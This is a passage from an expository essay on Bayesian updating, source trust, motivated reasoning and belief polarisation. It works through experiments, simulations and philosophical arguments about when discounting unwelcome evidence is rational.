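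Most of these experiments also give people little reason to distrust the source. The research on gun control and the death penalty was attributed to invented authors, so participants could not already have had a low opinion of them or a reason to trust one team more than another. These experiments therefore test the part of the theory that predicts parallel movement.

The main exception Coppock allows is the group cue, a message about which group supports a policy. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more favourable to it and Democrats less. A voter who thinks the other party usually backs bad policies can reasonably treat its support as a warning, just as Bob learned to do with a source he expected to mislead him. *Change my view* (2026) applies the same point to persuasion, which may fail because people's background beliefs differ rather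 than because they are irrational. The vitriolic messages in *The Fairest Test* may work similarly if they convince a reader that the writer is hostile, though they may simply make her angry.

Coppock stresses that a Bayesian can respond to evidence in any direction and by any amount, given a suitable likelihood ratio, so parallel movement cannot prove that people use Bayes' rule. But if they do, parallel movement implies that opposed groups largely agree about what the evidence in these experiments means. A reliable case of backfire could disprove a narrower theory, in which nobody treats a message as evidence for its opposite.

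In a published discussion of the book, the political scientist Diana Mutz asks whether parallel persuasion means the two sides will never agree. They can agree, but only if the evidence keeps pointing one way, as it did when the guide and the tourist heard one denial after another. If people hear as much for one side as for the other, or forget most of what they hear within weeks, they will stay roughly where they started.

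### Whether trust divides along with belief

The theory also predicts that people will come to trust different sources, as Alice and Bob did. Bob lost trust in their source even as his belief moved towards its claim, so a researcher who asked him only about the source would have thought that he had rejected the claim.

In the 2014 replication of Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment, opponents of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence at −1.54 for persuasiveness, and supporters rated it at 4.00. Yet reports that found deterrence strengthened opponents' belief in it at least as much as supporters'. A low rating therefore does not show that evidence had no effect. Lord and colleagues accepted that it can be reasonable to rate evidence higher when it agrees with what a person already has good reason to believe.

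Outside the laboratory, people's trust in news sources is sharply divided by party, as the 2020 survey about Fox News showed. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* cites a 2020 study by Sander van der Linden and others which found that people agree that misinformation exists, and even on how much there is, but disagree about whether it leans left or right.

The same paper shows how this disagreement can stop people learning. Suppose a quarter of all messages are misinformation, unrelated to the facts, and the rest are correct 60 per cent of the time. People see that 54 per cent of messages favour the left-wing answer to a question. They would see this either if the left were correct and 64 per cent of the misinformation came from the right, or if the right were correct and 96 per cent of the misinformation came from the left. If people initially think every division of the misinformation is equally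 likely, they learn nothing about the answer from the messages. Everybody keeps their original opinion, and each side can blame the other for the messages that contradict it.

Surveys of trust fit this prediction but are weak evidence for it. People may distrust an outlet because it contradicted their beliefs, or because a politician they admire attacked it, or they may have picked up both their opinions and their trust from family and friends. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the same people's trust in a source before and after it contradicted their beliefs.

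### Distrust or wishful thinking

The usual alternative explanation to Bayesian distrust is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards conclusions they want to be true. According to Coppock's 2019 draft, the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who did much to establish the idea, admitted in 1990 that critics could reinterpret all the evidence for it "in entirely cognitive, nonmotivational terms".

Suppose two voters in an experiment both think a policy has a 0.90 chance of working. One has studied it carefully, and the other belongs to the party that proposed it and would like it to succeed. Both then read a report that it has failed. Both can reasonably conclude that the report is probably mistaken, rate it as poor and change their minds only a little. If wishful thinking affected the second voter, it did so before the experiment began, so her response to the report will not reveal it. Little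 and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this objection from a 1993 paper by Jonathan Koehler to more recent work by Druckman and McGrath (2019) and by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020). Little (2025) sets it out formally.

A researcher could detect bias in how people read a report by comparing how far it moved their beliefs with how far it should have. This requires knowing the report's likelihood ratio, which nobody knows for an ordinary news story. Several study designs avoid this problem.

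One approach is to use artificial messages with a known chance of being true, as in the tasks with bags and balls, and compare people's responses to good and bad news of equal strength.

In a 2024 experiment by Thaler, participants answered a factual question with the figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message, which could be false, that the true answer was above or below that figure. Since they gave each possibility a probability of one half, the message should not change a Bayesian's trust in its source. Participants nevertheless tended to trust messages that pointed towards what they wanted to believe. Reasonable distrust does not easily explain this result, because the design removed any reason to find one message less plausible than the other.

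Some experiments vary what people stand to lose. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, women read an article claiming that heavy coffee drinking raised their risk of a disease. Heavy coffee drinkers found the article less convincing than light drinkers did when it described the disease as serious, but the two groups found it equally convincing when it described the disease as harmless. Benoît and Dubra noticed that in both cases heavy drinkers put their own risk of getting the disease about 30 per cent higher than light drinkers did. This weakens the case for motivated reasoning, because heavy drinkers apparently believed the threatening article just as much even though they criticised it more.

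Little and Nunnari's own design varies the order in which people learn things. Order makes no difference to an exact Bayesian, but somebody who wants her party to be right will read an argument differently if she already knows which side her party is on. In their first study, participants considered real US ballot propositions that had drawn support and opposition from both parties. Some learned that politicians or groups from one party supported a proposition before reading reasons for or against it, and others read the reasons first.

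Participants rated reasons that matched their party's side as more persuasive, and an endorsement from their own party affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour. The endorsement had no more effect when it came first, and participants did not remember reasons that matched their party's side any better. They may have followed their party simply because they thought it usually backed good policies, rather than through motivated reasoning, which is how earlier researchers might have explained these results.

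In the second study, a random draw decided whether participants had to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before they read the information, and others only afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people who argued against. Among those who knew beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. People who knew their side also drifted towards it as they read, which accounted for about half of the extra effect of knowing beforehand.

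Honest learners with limited memories can also show order effects, as Bob did when he kept only a summary of his beliefs, so an order effect alone does not prove motivated reasoning. Little and Nunnari therefore rely on the contrast between the two studies, which presented information in similar ways but differed in whether people had to argue. They suggest that politicians and activists, who spend much of their time arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

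## Whether the discounting is rational

Someone can doubt an unwelcome report without wanting it to be false and still be wrong to doubt it, so the absence of motivated reasoning does not show that she is right to discount it.

One argument for discounting is that sources err and contradict each other, so nobody can treat every message as true. An improbable claim is also evidence that its source is bad, because bad sources make false claims more often than good ones. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of being told that the Earth is flat. Suppose a listener gives this one chance in a million and thinks, as Alice and Bob did, that a source has a 0.6 chance of being good (right 90 per cent of the time) and is otherwise bad (right 20 per cent of the time). Bayes' rule raises her belief in a flat Earth to about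 1.6 in a million and lowers her trust in the source from 0.60 to 0.16. To keep her trust at 0.60, she would have to think that good and bad sources are equally likely to call the Earth flat.

A learner who discounts a source by Bayes' rule reasons correctly from her starting beliefs, but the rule does not determine whether those beliefs were reasonable. If she had no good grounds for doubting a claim, she had no good grounds for distrusting the source because it made that claim.

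### Using a belief to judge a source, and the source to support the belief

Bob seems to argue in a circle. He distrusts the source because it asserts a claim he doubts, and he might then keep doubting the claim because he distrusts the source. If such reasoning were allowed, anyone could confirm any opinion.

An exact Bayesian does not do this. Suppose a source checks a claim n times, with independent errors, and asserts it k times. The listener thinks the source may be one of several kinds, where kind i has a starting probability pᵢ and is right with probability rᵢ. The likelihood ratio of the whole series of messages is

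Σ pᵢ · rᵢᵏ · (1 − rᵢ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by Σ pᵢ · (1 − rᵢ)ᵏ · rᵢⁿ⁻ᵏ

This expression doesn't include Bob's belief in the claim. He and Alice started with the same beliefs about the source, so they get the same ratio, and each multiplies it by their own starting odds once. Bob also comes to trust the source less, but he doesn't use that lower trust to update his belief in the claim again.

The circle appears when a listener updates step by step, keeping only her latest belief and trust. The table shows what happens if the source asserts the claim several times.

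| Assertions heard | Alice, exact | Alice, step by step | Bob, exact | Bob, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | 0.23 | 0.003 |

The two methods agree after one message. At the second message, the step-by-step Bob uses a level of trust that his doubt about the claim has already lowered, but he has forgotten why it fell. His doubt now counts twice, and again with every further message. The exact Bob moves slowly towards the claim, while the step-by-step Bob becomes almost certain that it is false.

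It may be rational for Bob to let his doubt about one claim affect how much he trusts the source on another subject. The first claim is evidence about the source's reliability, and that reliability affects how much weight he should give the second claim, so he uses each piece of information once.

### Whether judging sources by their claims makes people more accurate

People cannot keep track of every link between claims and sources, so they probably use something like the step-by-step method, which could still be a good rule of thumb. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested it with simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* Each simulated learner initially gave a claim a probability of 0.5, expected its source to be right about two times in three, and heard ten messages from that source. The source's true reliability varied between runs. Some learners revised their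 trust after every message, and others kept it fixed.

The two groups were about equally accurate, though the learners with fixed trust did slightly better when the source was usually right. Neither group coped with a source that was usually wrong. They began by trusting it a little, so they believed its first messages, and its later messages seemed to confirm that it was reliable.

Double counting is only part of the problem, because an exact learner would not always do better. Suppose her starting estimate of the source's reliability also averages two thirds, and she considers each reliability plausible in proportion to its value, so that 0.8 is four times as plausible as 0.2. Then n messages, k of which assert the claim, have a likelihood ratio of (k + 1)/(n − k + 1). Ten assertions out of ten multiply her odds by 11, compared with 1,024 for a learner with fixed trust. The table gives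 the average squared gap between belief and truth after ten messages, for learners who start at 0.5. Lower scores are better, and a learner who ignored the messages would score 0.25.

| Source is right | Fixed trust of two thirds | Exact updating of trust | Knows the source's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.015 | 0.074 | 0.013 |
| 67% of the time | 0.098 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| 30% of the time | 0.766 | 0.459 | 0.067 |

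Doubting a source protects the exact learner if it is misleading but makes her less accurate if it is good. If the reliability of sources really varied as she assumes, no other method would be more accurate on average. She would do better to trust sources without question if most are good, and to ignore a source that is wrong 70 per cent of the time.

Once Hahn and colleagues told their learners how often claims of a given kind are true, those who revised their trust in a source did somewhat better than those who did not, although the errors stayed large for many combinations of source and claim. A learner who knows that most claims of some kind are false can lower its trust in a source that keeps asserting them.

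Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated a network of 50 learners for 50 rounds. With evidence that was right 66 per cent of the time, learners who talked to each other and revised their trust were ahead after about 20 rounds. Learners with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the groups that revised their trust had split or settled on the wrong answer. Whether the early lead is worth the later errors depends on the decision, and someone deciding whether there is a tiger in the forest needs an answer quickly. The researchers reported that they did not fully agree on how to interpret the result.

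Discounting looks much better when people know how common bad sources are. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) simulates communities of 64 people who test a new option against a slightly worse old one and report their results to everyone. Everybody knows what share of members report unreliably, but not who they are. In some communities members ignore this and trust every report, and in others they set their confidence in each report equal to the share of reliable members. The table shows how often communities that reached agreement settled on the better option.

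| Reliable members | What the others report | Members trust everything | Members discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | (nobody unreliable) | 97.8% | (nothing to discount) |
| Half | Random results | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| Half | Misleading results | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| A quarter | Random results | 70.0% | 96.9% |
| A quarter | Misleading results | 1.8% | 93.8% |

Ball and colleagues conclude that discounting is more accurate but usually slower. The delay is clear when unreliable members report at random. With a quarter of members reliable, the median community that found the truth took 1,315 rounds if it discounted and 847 if it did not. But when half the members reported misleading results, the communities that discounted were faster as well, taking 633 rounds rather than 1,118.

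These people succeed because they know what share of the members are unreliable. Hahn and colleagues' learners had to work out their source's reliability from its messages, and mostly could not.

### Dismissing all contrary evidence

The philosopher Saul Kripke devised a paradox that seems to justify ignoring evidence against one's beliefs. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* presents a version for justified belief. Suppose I justifiably believe that the death penalty deters murder. It follows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. I want to believe the truth, and ignoring misleading evidence seems a sensible way to do so. I may therefore ignore any evidence I find against my belief.

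Gilbert Harman found the mistake in the dogmatist's reasoning. I am justified in thinking that contrary evidence would mislead me only while I am justified in my belief, and the evidence may remove that justification when it arrives. The museum guide's case shows this in degrees of confidence. Before anyone contradicted her, she was 99 per cent confident that a denial would be wrong. After one denial she was 96 per cent confident that it was wrong, and after four she was only 28 per cent confident that they were. She discounted each denial, but she judged it by her confidence after hearing it, whereas Kripke's dogmatist judges it by the confidence he had before.

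Kelly adds that the dogmatist's opinions depend on the order in which he happens to encounter evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, he will believe whichever he consults first and dismiss the other. An exact Bayesian does not have this fault, but someone who updates step by step has it to some extent.

According to Kelly, the people in experiments on polarisation are not dogmatists of this kind, because they pay more attention to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence. He asks whether that is any better, and compares two versions of Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues who doubts that the soul is immortal. Socrates gives him an argument that it is. The first Cebes concludes that the argument must be faulty because its conclusion is false. The second examines the argument more closely because of his doubt, and finds a real fault that he would otherwise have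 missed. Kelly thinks the second Cebes has done nothing wrong in rejecting the argument, because the fault he found would be as good a reason for someone who believed in immortality to reject it.

Kelly argues that how strongly a fact supports a theory depends on the rival explanations a person knows about. Suppose one state has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than its neighbour. An opponent of the death penalty will look for other causes of the difference, and a supporter may not. The two can then draw different conclusions from the same fact, each appropriate given the explanations they know. How long to spend looking for explanations is a practical matter that depends on things like how much time they have.

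But a person who knows that she examines unwelcome studies more closely has further evidence to take into account. Suppose half of all studies are flawed, and that flawed studies are right 50 per cent of the time and sound ones 80 per cent. She finds 80 per cent of the flaws in unwelcome studies and 20 per cent of those in welcome ones. An unwelcome study in which she finds no flaw is then right with probability 0.75, a likelihood ratio of 3, and a welcome one with probability 0.67, a likelihood ratio of 2.

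If she reads ten studies on each side, and the two sets are equally good, she will find no flaw in about nine of the welcome ones and six of the unwelcome ones. If she gives every apparently sound study a likelihood ratio of 3, her odds will rise 27-fold. If she allows for her own checking habits, each of the nine welcome studies multiplies her odds by only 2, while each of the six unwelcome ones still divides them by 3, so her odds end up at about 0.7 times what they were. Looking harder at unwelcome evidence is reasonable if she then gives less credit to the welcome evidence that she barely checked.

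### When people can see their own drift coming

A Bayesian cannot expect her belief to move in a particular direction on average, because if she did, she would already have moved it. Dorst argues that people often do expect this. For example, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate work. He had not yet decided whether philosophers can soundly distinguish statements that are true because of what their words mean from those that are true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford accepted this distinction, and most at Harvard rejected it. Once Cohen had chosen Oxford, he could predict what he would come to think, although his choice was no evidence about the question.

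Dorst concludes that the usual models of polarisation are incomplete, because in them only an onlooker can foresee how a person's beliefs will drift. In real life, people who leave home for a liberal city or a conservative town often know which way their own politics will go.

Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, replies that such predictions are harmless, because somebody who is 80 per cent sure of a claim expects future evidence to support it, and will become surer when it does. This is true but does not answer the objection. She also expects a small chance of a larger fall in confidence, so on average she expects to remain 80 per cent sure. Cohen had no opinion to project into the future, but still expected to acquire one.

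Defenders of the standard models can give a better answer based on discounting. Cohen knew that Oxford would give him persuasive arguments for one side. If he thought he would hear equally persuasive arguments there whether or not that side was right, they had a likelihood ratio of 1 for him and should not have changed his credence. On this view, his drift was predictable because he failed to discount his teachers and friends enough. Dorst objects that most of our own political convictions formed the same way, and that it makes no sense to hold a belief while calling it irrational. A defender can accept this and say that we should hold those convictions less firmly.

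Dorst's own explanation drops the standard assumption that a rational person always knows how she ought to respond to her evidence. He uses word puzzles, in which someone sees a word with missing letters and must judge whether any real word fits. If she finds one, she is certain that a word fits, but if she doesn't, her evidence is ambiguous, because there may be no such word or she may have missed it.

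Suppose she faces 100 puzzles, half of them have a solution, and she solves half of those. If she knew her own success rate, she would give each of the other 75 puzzles a one-third probability of having a solution, and her average probability across all 100 would stay at 0.50. But she doesn't know it, so she may not know how far to lower her belief. If she lowers it only to 0.47, her average rises to 0.60, and she becomes almost certain that more than half of the puzzles have solutions. She could have predicted this before she started. Yet she is more accurate overall after looking at the puzzles, because her average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.18, compared with 0.17 for somebody who knew her own success rate.

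Arguments can work the same way if it is easier to recognise a flaw in the other side's case than to be sure there is none in one's own. Dorst proves that, if rational updates are those a person can expect to make her more accurate, predictable polarisation can be rational only when evidence is ambiguous. The proof does not establish how much real polarisation comes from ambiguity. A person who checked her puzzle answers would learn how many words she tends to miss, and the drift would shrink. People can rarely check their answers in politics, which makes Dorst's account more plausible there than in puzzles.

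### Reasoning well from a wrong model

A learner can follow Bayes' rule and still discount a reliable source. Suppose five newspapers print the same story from one news agency that is right 80 per cent of the time, and a reader takes them for five independent reports. She multiplies her odds by 4 for each newspaper, so a belief of 0.50 becomes 0.999, when it should be 0.80. A sixth newspaper, also right 80 per cent of the time, investigates independently and reports the opposite. The evidence is now evenly balanced, so her belief should return to 0.50, but it falls only to 0.996. She concludes that the one newspaper that did its own reporting has almost certainly made a mistake.

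Her treatment of the sixth newspaper follows from her earlier confidence. Her mistake was to assume that the other five reported independently. If she also judges newspapers by how often they agree with each other, she will come to trust the five that copy and distrust the one that does not.

Assuming the wrong error rate for a source does similar damage. The learner with fixed trust scored 0.015 when her source was slightly better than she supposed and 0.766 when it was usually wrong. If she had given some probability to the source being misleading, as the exact learner did, the second score would have fallen to 0.459, but she would have learned more slowly from good sources.

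### What is reasonable for one person and what is good for everyone

Begby defends a much stronger form of discounting, which he thinks can be reasonable even when it damages public life. No one can check everything, so people need others, whom Begby calls peers, to inform them and test their reasoning. A person can only choose her peers by starting from what she already believes. If she thinks a claim is true, she must think that people who agree with her are more likely to have judged the evidence well, and she trusts them more on other questions. People who repeatedly disagree with her come to look like "anti-peers", who are wrong more often than chance, and their support for a policy becomes a reason for her to oppose it.

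Suppose a learner gives a probability of 0.80 to a group being right 70 per cent of the time, 0.15 to it guessing, and 0.05 to it being wrong 70 per cent of the time. The group then disagrees with her on ten unrelated questions, on each of which she is 80 per cent sure. The reliability she expects of the group falls from 0.65 to 0.38, so she should treat its next opinion as weak evidence for the opposite view.

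Begby also relies on the fact that political disagreements come in patterns. Two people who disagree about abortion often disagree about the soul and about when a person's life begins. This weakens his argument, because disagreements over opinions that tend to be true or false together are not separate evidence of unreliability. If all ten of the learner's disagreements with the group follow from one underlying question, and she is 80 per cent sure of her answer to it, the reliability she expects of the group falls only from 0.65 to 0.63. She would have to be much surer, or find unrelated disagreements, before she could reasonably treat the group's belief in a claim as evidence that the claim is false.

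Begby argues that when people are trying to deceive each other, a circle of trusted peers may be a person's best protection, even if critics would call it an echo chamber. He accepts that society would be better off if fewer people lived in one. But a single person who left hers would face the same hostile debate with less protection, and would hardly change it. His argument assumes that her evidence supports her initial beliefs. If one of those beliefs is well supported but false, the same advice will lead her to trust the wrong peers, and nothing they tell her is likely to reveal the mistake.

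Conversely, a habit that makes individuals less accurate can help their group. In Kevin Zollman's simulations, which Ball and colleagues extend, closely connected communities agree faster but are less likely to agree on the truth. A few members who are slow to accept the majority view may keep testing a neglected option long enough to discover that it is better, though most of them would have been more accurate in the meantime if they had gone along with the majority.

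### What a careful learner can do

The surest way to avoid judging a source by one's own opinions is to check its answers to questions that events have settled. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability anyone can work out by comparing its results with later births. This still requires trusting whoever recorded the births, but people rarely dispute those records.

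A learner often has no way to check what a source says. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, which describes a simulation program, gives the example of criminal trials, where a court must usually judge a witness without ever learning for certain what happened. A juror can still write down what she thinks of the witness before hearing the testimony. If her opinion of him later changes, she will know how much of the change came from what he said, and she can revise that part when other evidence about the case comes in. Her record preserves the link that the step-by-step Bob forgot.

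A learner can also allow for the chance that her own reasoning is at fault. Bob was 90 per cent sure that the claim was false, and after the source asserted it he expected the source to be right only 39 per cent of the time. Suppose he had thought his reasoning equally likely to be sound or worthless, and that if it was worthless he should have been 50 per cent sure. His starting belief in the claim would then have been 30 per cent instead of 10 per cent. He would still have trusted the source less after it contradicted him, but he would have expected it to be right 52 per cent of the time, and its next message would have moved him slightly towards what it said instead of away.
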